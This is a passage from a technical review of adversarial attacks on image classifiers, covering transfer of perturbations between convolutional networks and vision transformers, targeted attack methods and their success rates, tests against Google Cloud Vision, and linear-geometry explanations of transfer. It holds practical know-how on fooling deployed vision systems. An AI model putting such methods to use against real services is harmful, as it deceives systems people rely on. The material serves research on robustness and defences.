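|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | convolutional | 44.5 | 71.0 | 46.5 | 42.2 | 41 |
| ViT-B | transformer | 86.6 | 74.7 | 52.2 | 49.7 | 33 |
| ConvNeXt-L | convolutional | 197.8 | 78.8 | 61.7 | 60.1 | 24 |
| Swin-L | transformer | 196.5 | 79.7 | 63.9 | 62.3 | 22 |

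In the first two rows, ViT-B leads ResNet-101 by 7.5 points under AutoAttack, but the gap can't be attributed to the transformer architecture alone, because ViT-B has almost twice as many parameters and the training recipes differed. All four networks trained on perturbations from three-step PGD at 4/255, but ResNet-101 had a shorter schedule and a different optimiser, while the other three trained for 300 passes through the data with stronger augmentation. The size of the gap also depends on the attack, and under PGD alone it is 5.7 points.

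ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L make a fairer comparison because they are nearly the same size and have more similar training recipes. Swin-L leads by 2.2 points, or 22 of the 1,000 images, and another sample of images could easily shrink or reverse that lead. By contrast, the two convolutional networks differ by 17.9 points and the two transformers by 12.6. In this group, size, training and detailed design matter more than whether the network uses convolution or attention.

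All the attack columns measure untargeted attacks, so they don't show how often an attacker could steer these networks to a chosen class. They also cover only small changes to ordinary photographs. Reznik and colleagues assembled the four networks to study whether robust classifiers divide images into categories as people do. They generated 1,008 images on which pairs of these networks disagreed and asked 60 people to choose between the two predicted classes. Each network matched people's choices about half the time on the images designed to set it against another network, as guessing would. The majority view of other participants matched those choices at least 85% of the time.

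Using RobustBench to rank whole families would need similar care, because its entries are not independent. Reznik and colleagues took the 24 highest-ranked ImageNet networks from the leaderboard in February 2025 and found that other researchers had built three of them on the trained weights of ConvNeXt-L or Swin-L. Counting the transformers and convolutional networks near the top would therefore count some of the same training more than once.

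## Whether one perturbation steers several architectures

Steering several architectures with one perturbation requires targeted transfer, which is usually much harder to achieve than untargeted transfer.

### The first tests on ImageNet

In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) ran the first extensive test of targeted transfer between ImageNet networks. They used 100 photographs that five convolutional networks all classified correctly. The networks were three ResNets of different depths, VGG-16 (a plain stack of convolutional layers) and GoogLeNet (an early form of Inception, whose blocks apply filters of several sizes in parallel). For each photograph, they chose a target class far in meaning from the true class. They computed perturbations on each network and tested them on the other four.

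Untargeted perturbations fooled another network on 61% to 95% of the images. Targeted perturbations always worked on the network used to compute them, but made another network output the target class on only 0% to 4% of the images. Even when Liu and colleagues counted any appearance of the target class in the top five predictions as a success, the highest rate was 10%. The typical (root-mean-square) change in these targeted perturbations was about 23 brightness levels out of 255, more than any perturbation within an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255 can reach, and making them larger did not help.

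Liu and colleagues then attacked an ensemble, computing each perturbation on four networks together and testing it on the fifth. The targeted success rate on the fifth network rose to between 38% and 46% for the ResNets, 24% for VGG-16 and 11% for GoogLeNet. The ensemble used against each ResNet included the other two ResNets, so the VGG-16 and GoogLeNet results are better measures of transfer to an unfamiliar design.

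The four-pixel classifiers A and B from the first section show why an ensemble helps. An attacker who knows both classifiers changes only the two pixels that they respond to in the same way, and a third classifier that resembles both will probably respond to those pixels too.

Success also depends on how the attacker combines the networks. Liu and colleagues averaged the target's probability over the four networks and minimised the negative logarithm of that average. If three networks give the target a probability near 1 and the fourth gives it almost none, the average is still 0.75 and the loss is only 0.29, so steering the fourth network would lower the loss only slightly. In their test, the targeted success rate on networks inside the ensemble ranged from 63% to 99%. Later attackers have also averaged the networks' logits or losses. With averaged losses, a network that the attack has not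 yet steered still raises the average substantially.

### More steps and a different loss

Zhao and colleagues found that targeted transfer from a single network had been difficult partly because attackers stopped too early. Most researchers had taken earlier results to mean that such transfer was extremely difficult, but attackers had typically run 20 steps or fewer, which is enough for untargeted transfer. Zhao and colleagues ran 300 steps with a budget of 16/255 and compared cross-entropy with the plain logit loss.

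When perturbations made on ResNet-50 were tested on DenseNet-121, cross-entropy and the logit loss had similar targeted success rates after 20 steps, 26.9% and 29.3%. After 300 steps the rates were 42.6% and 72.5%. The logit loss gained more from the extra steps because its gradient doesn't fade as cross-entropy's does, and raising the target class's score further above the others on the surrogate helps the perturbation work on other networks. Logit-loss perturbations made on ResNet-50 reached 62.7% on VGG-16 but only 9.4% on Inception-v3. *Logit Margin Matters* reports nearly the same rates from a rerun of the logit attack, averaged over five runs.

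The success rate also depends on where the target class ranks in the predictions for the clean image. When Zhao and colleagues chose the second-ranked class, cross-entropy had a higher targeted success rate than the logit loss (89.9% against 83.8%). When they chose the lowest-ranked of the 1,000 classes, cross-entropy fell to 25.1% and the logit loss to 52.8%, so comparing the losses only on easy targets would have led them to choose the worse one for hard targets.

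More steps and the logit loss are not enough alone. All the attacks by Zhao and colleagues also used momentum, shifting and random resizing. *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Reverse Adversarial Perturbation* (2022) reports how often targeted attacks made on ResNet-50 succeeded on Inception-v3 with each aid added separately, using the logit loss and 400 steps. The plain attack succeeded on 0.1% of images, and adding momentum or shifting did not change that. Random resizing raised the rate to 1.5%, and Admix, which blends a little of another photograph into the image at each step, raised it to 5.8%. The paper's own technique adds a second small perturbation that works against the attack, so the attacker has to find a perturbation that still succeeds when slightly disturbed. Combined with Admix, this technique reached 19.6%.

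### How the main aids work

A perturbation can exploit details of one network's weights that no other network shares, much as a classifier can memorise details of its training images. Most methods for improving transfer between networks alter the surrogate network or its input during the attack, so that only patterns that still work despite these changes build up over many steps.

In random resizing, the attacker resizes the image by a random amount at each step, then pads it to a fixed size so that it lands at a random position. The attacker computes the gradient through these changes and uses it to update the original pixels. Over many steps, the updates reinforce patterns that work at many sizes and positions, but push patterns that need exact alignment with the surrogate's filters in inconsistent directions. Of the three techniques that Zhao and colleagues tested, only random resizing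 produced substantial targeted transfer by itself.

**Shifting.** The attacker could also average the gradients from many shifted copies of the image, but this would be slow. If the network responds to a shifted image much as it responds to the original, the gradient for the shifted image is roughly the original gradient, shifted by the same amount. Averaging over shifts is then about the same as blurring a single gradient, which takes almost no extra computation. Zhao and colleagues suggest that shifting helps less than resizing because the blur stays the same throughout the attack, while the resizing changes at every step.

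**Learned and local transformations.** L2T ("Learn to Transform") is an attack that learns which combination of image transformations to apply at each step. *Everywhere Attack* (Zeng, Cui and colleagues, 2025) uses heat maps of the regions that contribute most to the target class's logit to show that a surrogate and a victim often rely on different parts of the image. Its attack divides the image into a 4 × 4 grid, picks nine of the 16 blocks at random, and makes nine copies of the image that each show one block on a plain background. It then pushes these copies and the whole image towards the target class at the same time, in the hope that at least one block falls in a region the victim relies on.

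Zeng and colleagues tested this explanation with 200 images and VGG-16 as the surrogate. The surrogate's heat map covered 38% of ResNet-50's in an ordinary cross-entropy attack and 65% in the everywhere version. In a larger test, the targeted success rate rose from 0.3% to 16.4%. Mismatched heat maps are therefore probably one cause of failure, but covering most of the victim's heat map is clearly not enough to steer it.

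Clean Feature Mixup (CFM) applies Admix's idea of mixing in other images to the features inside the network. After certain layers, the attack randomly mixes the perturbed image's features with features from clean images of other things. The perturbation has to produce the target class despite the mixed-in features, so a weak pattern that relies on one layer's exact values tends to fail.

The attacker can also train a second network, called a generator, that takes an image and outputs a perturbation. Training takes a lot of computation, but each attack then needs only one pass through the generator. TTP, a well-known method, trains a separate generator for each pair of surrogate and target class, so covering 1,000 classes on four surrogates would take 4,000 generators. Zhao and colleagues compared TTP with their own logit attack on ten target classes, transferring perturbations from ResNet-50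 to DenseNet-121. TTP had the higher targeted success rate when perturbations were limited to 16/255 (79.6% against 75.9%), but the logit attack did better at 8/255 (44.5% against 37.5%). M3D, a later method, trains one generator against two surrogates and penalises perturbations on which the surrogates disagree.

An attacker whose surrogate is a vision transformer can alter the backward pass so that the perturbation relies less on that network's own attention pattern. Wang and colleagues tested three attacks that do this. The first, described earlier, leaves out the gradient through the attention weights. Token Gradient Regularization (TGR) scales gradients down and removes the most extreme entries after the attention and processing steps. Adaptive Token Tuning (ATT) rescales the gradient in each layer to reduce its variance and drops selected patches. All three succeeded on at least 95%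 of images on the ViT surrogate. On ResNet-50, their untargeted success rates were 47.3%, 57.9% and 61.1% respectively.

### How often targeted attacks succeed now

The table gives success rates in per cent from the 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. It covers five targeted attacks and, for contrast, MI-FGSM, an untargeted attack that adds only momentum. The last row averages the share of failed attempts over the seven victims, excluding ResNet-50.

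| Network | Logit (targeted) | CFM (targeted) | Everywhere (targeted) | M3D (targeted) | L2T (targeted) | MI-FGSM (untargeted) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (surrogate) | 57.2 | 99.1 | 99.8 | 88.5 | 100.0 | 99.9 |
| VGG-16 | 22.8 | 54.2 | 64.2 | 89.2 | 80.5 | 57.9 |
| MobileNet-v2 | 16.7 | 62.9 | 72.7 | 79.8 | 88.6 | 53.4 |
| Inception-v3 | 19.4 | 46.9 | 44.5 | 59.0 | 79.4 | 37.4 |
| ViT | 2.4 | 21.6 | 23.0 | 32.5 | 41.5 | 14.5 |
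| PiT | 5.5 | 38.1 | 46.0 | 35.8 | 75.3 | 22.5 |
| Visformer | 24.7 | 63.7 | 72.6 | 76.4 | 93.6 | 26.2 |
| Swin | 10.5 | 46.0 | 54.7 | 60.5 | 84.3 | 28.1 |
| Average failure | 85 | 52 | 46 | 38 | 22 | 66 |

L2T, the best of these targeted attacks, fails in 22% of attempts on average, ranging from 6% on Visformer to 59% on ViT. The other four have average failure rates between 38% and 85%. L2T scores higher than Everywhere Attack on all eight ordinary networks in Wang and colleagues' table, although they name Everywhere Attack as the leader among the attacks that transform the image.

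These rates are far above the 0% to 4% that Liu and colleagues found for single surrogates, and they include victims that work very differently from ResNet-50. With a good attack, one perturbation can therefore often steer several architectures to the same chosen class. L2T even does slightly better on Swin, a transformer, than on the convolutional networks VGG-16 and Inception-v3. Visformer's high score may be partly due to its convolutional layers, which it combines with attention.

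Wang and colleagues ran untargeted attacks for ten steps and targeted ones for 300, and L2T also uses far stronger aids, so the MI-FGSM column does not show that untargeted transfer is harder than targeted transfer. The difference in steps can even make the same attack's untargeted rate lower than its targeted rate, as with L2T on Visformer (88.0% untargeted, 93.6% targeted). Every targeted success is also an untargeted success, so the untargeted version would probably have done at least as well with more steps.

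An attack's untargeted score is a poor predictor of its targeted score. OPS, which applies random perturbations and transformations when computing its gradients, had the highest average untargeted score among attacks that transform the image, with 98.8% on VGG-16 and 90.6% on ViT. Its targeted scores on those models were 19.7% and 13.0%.

Attacking an ensemble of models has not closed the gap either. In the same benchmark, a plain targeted ensemble attack succeeded on about 99% of images against three convolutional networks but on fewer than 1% against ViT, PiT, Visformer and Swin. Evidently, a perturbation that steers several convolutional networks may not steer a transformer.

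The failure rates also depend on settings that vary between studies:

- *Trained weights.* Zhao and colleagues and Zeng and colleagues both measured targeted rates of about 62% for the logit attack from ResNet-50 to VGG-16, against 22.8% in the benchmark. There the attack failed on 43% of images even on ResNet-50 itself. A likely cause is the newer, more robust weights that Wang and colleagues recommend, though they did not test this.
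- *Surrogate.* When Zeng and colleagues combined CFM with their everywhere scheme, 30% of targeted attempts from ResNet-50 failed, averaged over four victims. From VGG-16, 74% failed.
- *Budget.* All the rates in the table are for 16/255, twice the limit below which Paniagua and colleagues call a perturbation imperceptible. Halving the budget cost Zhao and colleagues' logit attack about 31 points in their comparison with TTP.
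- *Defences.* On the benchmark's adversarially trained network, L2T failed in 99.8% of attempts. OPS was the exception among targeted attacks, with a success rate of 45.2%.

### From convolutional networks to transformers, and back

Studies disagree about which direction of transfer is harder, and the benchmark's untargeted results could support either answer. With a simple attack, convolutional networks look like poor surrogates for transformers. MI-FGSM succeeds on only 14.5% of images when transferred from ResNet-50 to ViT, while ATT succeeds on 61.1% from ViT to ResNet-50. The order reverses for the strongest attack in each direction. OPS reaches 90.6% from ResNet-50 to ViT, while LL2S, which exploits redundancy in the transformer's layers, reaches 76.8% from ViT to ResNet-50.

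Neither comparison isolates the effect of architecture, because the attack changes along with the direction of transfer. Some attacks cannot be run in both directions. *Latent Danger Zone* (2025), a study of transfer across architectures, points out that ATT depends on the structure of transformers and cannot use a convolutional surrogate. General methods such as momentum and resizing work on both types of model and are better suited to a comparison.

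Reversing the direction of transfer between two architectures also changes which network is attacked, and some networks are easier to fool whatever the surrogate. Perturbations that ATT computed on ViT succeeded more often on VGG-16 (79.7%) than on the transformer PiT (68.3%). The gap was largest for ATA, another untargeted attack computed on ViT, which fooled VGG-16 on 87.0% of images and the transformer Swin on 8.4%. If transfer depended mainly on architectural family, perturbations made on ViT should have worked better on Swin than on VGG-16. A high success rate from ViT to VGG-16 may therefore reflect VGG-16's fragility more than any similarity between the two networks.

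Large asymmetries also occur between convolutional networks. In the targeted tests by Zhao and colleagues, the logit attack succeeded on 62.7% of images when transferring from ResNet-50 to VGG-16, but on only 11.2% in the reverse direction. They suggest that ResNet's bypass connections make it a better surrogate, which would explain the asymmetry without reference to attention.

Targeted attacks sometimes steer a transformer as often as a convolutional network, or more often. Zeng and colleagues found that CFM, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, steered the transformer Swin on 41.5% of images and the convolutional Inception-v3 on 41.4%. With VGG-16 as the surrogate, the rates were 12.4% and 3.8%. Inception-v3 was also difficult to steer in tests by Zhao and colleagues, who suspect that its heavily engineered design is the reason. All four surrogates that Zeng and colleagues used were convolutional,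 as is ResNet-50, the surrogate for the targeted attacks in the table above. These results therefore show that targeted perturbations can transfer from convolutional networks to transformers, but they don't measure transfer in the other direction.

The surrogate's training can also change how the victims rank, so two studies of the same architectures can disagree if only one uses adversarially trained surrogates. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) reports that these surrogates produced stronger transfer attacks than ordinary ones in both directions between convolutional networks and ViTs.

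### A wider test on 41 networks

Most transfer tests cover a handful of victim networks, so a few unusual ones can distort the averages. In *NAT*, Nakka and Alahi (2025) tested untargeted perturbations on 41 ImageNet networks. They classed 16 as convolutional, seven as transformers and 18 as hybrid or efficient designs. They used 5,000 images and a perturbation budget of 10/255. Their fooling rate is the share of images whose predicted class changed.

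Nakka and Alahi's attack uses generators trained against a surrogate model, VGG-16. Earlier generators aimed to change all the features in one of the surrogate's middle layers. Nakka and Alahi examined one of these and found that about 83% of the layer's 512 channels, each the output of one filter, hardly changed. The most affected channels all responded to circular textures, and the generator added much the same circular pattern to every image. A perturbation of this kind transfers only if the victim model also relies on that texture.

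Nakka and Alahi therefore trained a separate generator to disrupt each channel. To save time, they first trained all 512 on about 3% of the ImageNet training images, then tested them on DenseNet-121 and fully trained the best 40.

A single perturbation from the best generator had an average fooling rate of 84.0% on the convolutional networks but 25.0% on the transformers. The best earlier methods reached 71.5% and 18.9%. Trying ten generators and counting a success if any of them worked raised the rates to 93.9% and 44.9%, and trying all 40 raised them to 96.2% and 53.5%. These higher rates require more access than strict transfer does, because the attacker needs to see the victim's output to know which perturbation worked.

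The low average covers seven transformers, so it is unlikely to reflect the oddities of a single ViT. But every perturbation came from one convolutional surrogate, and the generators were selected using another, which may have favoured patterns that suit convolutional networks. Nakka and Alahi conclude from the high rates that different networks represent similar concepts internally. This is plausible for the convolutional networks, but the evidence is weaker for the transformers, since three quarters of single perturbations did not change the prediction, and none of these tests measured whether an attacker could choose the new class.

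### When resizing hurts

Many transfer attacks randomly resize the image by default, but this doesn't help with every surrogate. In *The Scissors Effect*, Jiang and Chen (2026) varied the surrogate and how often the attack resized the image, but otherwise kept the attack the same. Their main tests used untargeted attacks with momentum, ten steps and a budget of 16/255. The victims were Inception-v3, ViT-B, Swin-B and ConvNeXt-B.

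The table gives untargeted success rates in per cent, without resizing and with resizing at every step. The surrogates are an ordinary ResNet-50 and an adversarially trained one.

| Victim | Ordinary surrogate, without → with | Adversarially trained surrogate, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 51.9 → 66.5 | 86.0 → 80.9 |
| ViT-B | 34.9 → 49.2 | 82.3 → 75.5 |
| Swin-B | 40.9 → 54.1 | 68.6 → 55.5 |
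| ConvNeXt-B | 48.3 → 64.6 | 66.9 → 50.7 |
| Average | 44.0 → 58.6 | 76.0 → 65.7 |

Against every victim, resizing improved the ordinary surrogate's attacks and weakened those of the adversarially trained one. The two curves move apart as resizing becomes more frequent, which gives the effect its name. Even with resizing, the adversarially trained surrogate produced better attacks than the ordinary one. The ranking of victims by how hard they were to fool also changed with the surrogate. Without resizing, ViT-B was the hardest of the four to fool with attacks from the ordinary ResNet-50, but the second easiest with attacks from the adversarially trained one.

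Jiang and Chen suggest an explanation based on noise in the gradient. An ordinary network's gradient can change a lot between slightly different copies of the same image. Resizing distorts the gradient, but combining gradients from many resized copies cancels some of the noise, and this gain outweighs the distortion. An adversarially trained network has a steadier gradient, so there is little noise to cancel and the distortion outweighs the gain. Their measurements fit this account, but they call it a candidate because other mechanisms could produce some of the same results. In a test that separated the transformation's two parts, resizing the image had about four times the effect of moving it.

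The effect is smaller on small images. On CIFAR-10, resizing at every step lowered the success rate of perturbations made on two adversarially trained surrogates by 8.4 and 7.1 points, but barely changed the rate for an ordinary ResNet-18. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, resizing changed success rates by at most 1.5 points and no longer had opposite effects on the two kinds of surrogate. The finding also covers only networks adversarially trained for ℓ∞ budgets.

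Researchers who test a defence using an adversarially trained surrogate with resizing will therefore tend to underestimate the attack and overestimate the defence. Zeng and colleagues' targeted attacks from adversarially trained surrogates worked well, but all of them included resizing, so it is unclear from these results whether targeted attacks would also work better without it.

### Targeted attacks on Google Cloud Vision

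Commercial image recognition services are a harder test because the attacker knows neither the architecture nor the training data. Liu and colleagues tested one such service, Clarifai, in 2016. By their own judgement, 18% of the targeted images made with an ensemble of models received labels close to the target, compared with 2% of those made with VGG-16 alone.

Zhao and colleagues tested attacks with 100 images on Google Cloud Vision, which returns up to ten labels with a confidence of at least 50%. They counted a targeted attack as successful if the target class, or a class with a similar meaning, appeared in the list, and an untargeted attack as successful if the true class was missing. They used an ensemble of four convolutional networks to make the perturbations. The targeted success rate was 18% with the logit loss and 7% with cross-entropy, and the untargeted rate was 51% with both.

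Zeng and colleagues repeated the targeted test in 2025 on 100 images, with an adversarially trained ResNet-50 as the only surrogate. For an attack to count as a success, the target only had to appear somewhere in the list of labels. The logit attack succeeded on 6% of images, or 11% with their everywhere scheme added. CFM succeeded on 26%, or 47% with the scheme. With so few images, the 47% could easily be off by ten points in either direction.

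The result shows that targeted transfer is possible beyond public ImageNet networks. It does not show how different the source and target architectures were, because Google's network might be convolutional, a transformer or a mixture of the two.

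## The explanation from geometry

In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues tried to explain susceptibility and transfer with a single argument. Its premises are that networks respond almost linearly to small changes, that an image has so many values that tiny changes add up, and that different networks have similar gradients. The first two are enough to explain why a single network is susceptible, but explaining transfer also requires the third.

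### Almost linear networks

According to early explanations, adversarial examples arise because deep networks are extremely nonlinear, which leaves tiny pockets of error close to virtually every correctly classified image. Goodfellow and colleagues argued instead that networks are too linear. Designers favour components such as the ReLU because nearly linear networks are easier to train.

Linear classifiers have no such pockets but were just as vulnerable. A logistic regression that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s with a 1.6% error rate misclassified 99% of them after one signed gradient step of 0.25. Goodfellow and colleagues also moved a single digit progressively further along the signed gradient of a deep classifier. The classifier's logits changed in long, nearly straight segments, and its prediction stayed wrong over a wide range of step sizes, which would not happen if the error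 were confined to a small pocket.

The results were different for a radial basis function network, a strongly nonlinear classifier in which each unit responds only to images near a learned centre. It misclassified 55.4% of the perturbed digits, but its average confidence in those mistakes was 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on clean images. It was also a poor classifier, and attempts to train deeper versions went badly.

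All of this evidence comes from small images and from networks without attention. Unlike a ReLU network, a vision transformer isn't piecewise linear, because attention multiplies weights by values, and both depend on the image. Any smooth function is approximately linear over a short enough distance, but the high white-box success rates on ViTs don't show that 8/255 is short enough, since iterative attacks recompute the gradient at every step.

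### Why the number of values matters

As in the first section, the best ℓ∞ perturbation of a linear score raises it by ε times the number of values n times the average size of the weights. If the weights come from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation s, their average size is s√(2/π), or about 0.8s, so

aligned change ≈ ε · s · n · √(2/π)

If a coin toss decides each sign instead, the typical (root-mean-square) change is

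random change ≈ ε · s · √n

The aligned perturbation changes the score √n · √(2/π) times as much as a random one typically does, although both have the same ℓ∞ norm. For 150,528 values, the ratio is 388 × 0.798, or about 310. With ε = 8/255 and s = 0.001, the aligned perturbation raises the score by 3.8, while the random one typically moves it by 0.012. To close the school bus's gap of 1.5, random noise would have to raise the score by 123 times the amount it typically moves it.

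The ratio explains why a network can withstand random noise yet fail under an aligned perturbation of the same size. But a large input alone doesn't make a classifier vulnerable. If a score is the average of all 150,528 pixel values, an aligned perturbation moves it 388 times as far as a typical random one, but still only by ε. A network is vulnerable when the ℓ1 norm of its margin gradients is large compared with the score gaps that the perturbation must close, and the number of pixels doesn't explain why training produces such gradients.

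### A condition for transfer

Call the surrogate A and the victim B, and start with just one margin, that of the target class over the class B currently predicts. The attacker has to raise this margin by some gap. Let g_A and g_B be its gradients in the two networks. Under an ℓ2 budget ε, the best first-order perturbation for A is

δ = ε · g_A / ‖g_A‖

On B, this perturbation raises the margin by

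g_B · δ = ε · ‖g_B‖ · cos θ

where θ is the angle between the two gradients. It closes B's gap if

cos θ > gap / (ε · ‖g_B‖) = r / ε

where r is the length of the smallest perturbation that would close the gap if the attacker had B's own gradient. With a budget ten times as large as r, a cosine of just over 0.1 is enough. The two coin-toss scores from the first section typically have a cosine of about 0.003, so even this weak alignment is far above chance. (For an ℓ∞ budget, the change in B's margin is ε times the dot product of g_B with the signs of g_A.) The four-pixel classifiers described earlier have a cosine of zero, so perturbations don't transfer between them at any budget.

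Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, reached a similar result for a linearised loss. In their analysis, transfer depends on the size of the victim's gradient, its alignment with the surrogate's, and how much the surrogate's loss surface varies with its training data. The last factor affects the search for a perturbation because a complex surrogate has accidental peaks in its loss, and an attack that stops on one may fail even on the same kind of classifier trained on different data. In tests on digits, faces and Android malware, simpler surrogates usually worked better.

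The condition also allows transfer to be easier in one direction than the other, because r depends on the victim even though the cosine is the same both ways. Zhao and colleagues' targeted attacks worked much better from ResNet-50 to VGG-16 than in reverse, which the condition predicts if VGG-16 has larger gradients relative to its margins.

With more than two classes, the two attack goals lead to different requirements on B. Write y for the true class, t for the target and ∇z for the gradient of a logit:

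- Untargeted: (∇z_j − ∇z_y) · δ > z_y − z_j for at least one wrong class j.
- Targeted: (∇z_t − ∇z_j) · δ > z_j − z_t for every class j other than t.

A targeted perturbation must satisfy 999 inequalities instead of one, usually with larger gaps. The cat image from the first section has logits of 7.1 for "cat", 5.3 for "dog" and −2.0 for "ostrich". If every margin gradient has an ℓ2 norm of 10 and the budget is 3, a perturbation needs a cosine of 0.06 with the gradient of the margin of "dog" over "cat" to cause an error. To produce "ostrich", it needs a cosine of 0.30 with the gradient for "ostrich" over "cat", 0.24 with the gradient for "ostrich" over "dog", and enough alignment with the gradients for "ostrich" over the other 997 classes.

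Raising the target's logit helps with every inequality, so having to satisfy them all doesn't make a targeted attack 999 times as hard. The difficult inequalities are probably those for classes that resemble the target, such as "crane", because the surrogate may separate the two birds by details that the victim doesn't use.

*TRS* (2021), a study of how to stop perturbations transferring within a group of networks, proves a lower bound on the probability that a targeted perturbation transfers between two networks. The bound has the form C − k√(1 − S), where C and k are constants and S is the lowest cosine between the networks' loss gradients over all images and labels. It rises as the gradients become more aligned, but the guarantee is weak. Even with the most favourable values of C and k, the bound is above zero only if S exceeds 0.5, and a single image on which the gradients disagree lowers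 S for the pair.

Perpendicular gradients don't rule out transfer either. Two jagged boundaries can run close together while facing in perpendicular directions almost everywhere. But if both networks are smooth, meaning that their gradients change slowly across image space, perpendicular gradients guarantee little transfer. *TRS* therefore penalised both similar gradients and a lack of smoothness during training, and transfer between the networks fell on three small-image datasets. This is better evidence than a correlation because the training changed gradient alignment, the suspected cause. However, it also changed smoothness, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of alignment.

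*Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (2023) uses the same two properties to study adversarially trained surrogates. Surrogates trained on small perturbations produced attacks that transferred better than an ordinary surrogate's, but transfer declined as the training perturbations grew larger. Adversarial training would explain both results if it makes a network smoother but gradually turns its gradients away from those of ordinary networks.

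### Shared directions on handwritten digits

Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, measured how many independent perturbations two networks share. The squared cosines between a gradient and any set of perpendicular directions add up to at most one. If a perturbation needs a cosine of at least r/ε to succeed, at most (ε/r)² perpendicular perturbations can work in a linear model, and Tramèr and colleagues show how to construct that many.

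In tests on two fully connected digit classifiers, an average of 44.28 perpendicular perturbations per image fooled the surrogate, and 24.87 of these also fooled the victim. Random mixtures of these perturbations fooled the surrogate 99% of the time and the victim 89%. For two convolutional networks, 15.18 perturbations fooled the surrogate and only 2.24 transferred, although mixtures still fooled the victim 63% of the time. The convolutional pair therefore shared about 15% of the directions, compared with 56% for the fully connected pair.

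The counts depend heavily on the perturbation budget ε, since doubling ε quadruples (ε/r)². Tramèr and colleagues allowed an ℓ2 norm of 5 on 784-pixel images, or about 46 of 255 brightness levels per pixel if spread evenly. Large shared subspaces at that budget don't imply large ones at 8/255 per pixel.

They also measured how far an image can move before a logistic regression, a support vector machine and a neural network each change their prediction. They did this in three directions: towards an adversarial example, towards a real image of another class, and towards a random point. For most pairs of classifiers, the two boundaries were closer to each other than the image was to either of them, so a perturbation that slightly overshoots the surrogate's boundary will usually cross the victim's too. Adversarial training of the victim moved its boundary, but not far. In the adversarial direction,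 the average distance between the boundaries of two neural networks grew from 0.32 to 0.63. The surrogate's own boundary was 1.64 from the image, so a perturbation of length 5 was still much longer than needed to cross both.

These tests counted any error, so they don't show whether the networks choose the same wrong class, which Goodfellow and colleagues had tested earlier. When a deep digit classifier and a shallow linear one both misclassified a perturbed image, they chose the same class 84.6% of the time, compared with about 11% for random choices among the nine wrong digits. A radial basis function network matched the deep classifier 54.3% of the time. Goodfellow and colleagues suggest that trained networks all resemble the linear classifier that the same data would produce. The agreement could also arise because some digits look alike, as 4 and 9 do.

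### One perturbation for many images

Universal perturbations provide evidence from ImageNet. In *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016), Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues looked for a single perturbation that would change a network's prediction for most images. Their method goes through a set of photographs one at a time. If the current perturbation doesn't change the prediction for a photograph, the method adds the smallest further change that does, then trims the total perturbation to a set size limit.

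The table gives the percentage of 50,000 photographs whose label changed, at a budget of 10/255. Each row is one perturbation, and CaffeNet is a version of AlexNet.

| Network used to compute the perturbation | CaffeNet | GoogLeNet | VGG-19 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 93.3 | 47.7 | 39.9 | 48.0 |
| GoogLeNet | 43.8 | 78.9 | 39.8 | 45.5 |
| VGG-19 | 57.2 | 53.6 | 77.8 | 58.0 |
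| ResNet-152 | 46.3 | 50.5 | 45.5 | 84.0 |

On CaffeNet, a universal perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of 2,000 (with pixel values from 0 to 255) changed 85% of labels, while random noise of the same norm changed 10%. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues estimate that random noise would need a norm of about 20,000 to fool the network on most images. A universal perturbation would need about the same norm if the decision boundaries near different images faced in unrelated directions. Theirs had a tenth of that norm, so the directions must be related.

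To check this, they took many images and found, for each one, the smallest perturbation that changed its label, which is perpendicular to the nearest boundary. They stacked these directions into a matrix. Its singular values fell off quickly, so most of the directions lie close to a low-dimensional subspace. A random vector of length 2,000 from the span of the first 100 singular vectors changed 38% of labels. This analysis covers CaffeNet alone, so it shows only that boundaries near different images are related within one network. The evidence for alignment between networks is in the table and comes entirely from convolutional networks.

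Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017), in *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, needed far fewer images. They chose a hidden layer and computed the Jacobian of its outputs for each of 64 photographs. They stacked the 64 matrices and looked for the single perturbation of fixed ℓ∞ norm that would change the layer's outputs most across all the photographs. The solution is a generalised singular vector. The full matrix would need about 30 terabytes, so they repeatedly multiplied a trial vector by the Jacobians and their transposes instead of building it.

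At a size of 10/255, the best perturbations changed 60% of labels on VGG-19, 52% on VGG-16 and 44% on ResNet-50. The one from VGG-19 also changed 60% on VGG-16 and 47% on ResNet-50, more than those networks' own best perturbations. It looked like a pattern of edges, and Khrulkov and Oseledets suggest that it disrupts the edge detection that all these networks learn. These results go beyond RisingAttacK, whose singular vectors come from one image and one network. But the linear reasoning holds only in part, because the first layer of ResNet-50 had a smaller singular value than a late layer (60 against 139), yet its perturbation changed more labels (44% against 34%).

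These perturbations were all untargeted. In Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' tests, most perturbed images were classified into a few dominant classes that nobody had chosen. Universal perturbations can also be targeted, and *A Survey On Universal Adversarial Attack* (2021) shows examples for several architectures with "sea lion" as the target class. Each architecture has its own perturbation, so the examples illustrate a shared susceptibility rather than the transfer of one perturbation between architectures.

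Even where perturbations transfer, the alignment between networks is only partial. *Generating Adversarial Examples with Controllable Non-Transferability* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) used the weights of two ImageNet networks to compute untargeted perturbations that would fool one but not the other. An ordinary attack on ResNet-50 fooled that network on 99.9% of images and VGG-16 on 50.3%. With a loss that also rewarded correct predictions by VGG-16, the rates were 99.6% and 0.6%. The first-order condition explains why the success rate on ResNet-50 barely fell. To leave B's margin unchanged, the attacker removes the part of the perturbation that lies along g_B, which at the same ℓ2 norm multiplies the effect on A by sin θ. If the gradients have a cosine of 0.1, 99.5% of the effect remains.

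### Where the linear picture fails

The first-order condition becomes less reliable as the budget ε grows. If a network's loss gradient changes by at most β per unit of distance, the linear estimate of the loss can be wrong by up to βε²/2, a term that also appears in the *TRS* bound. Doubling the budget doubles the estimated change in loss but quadruples the possible error. Transfer tests often use budgets as large as 16/255, where the linear estimate is least reliable.

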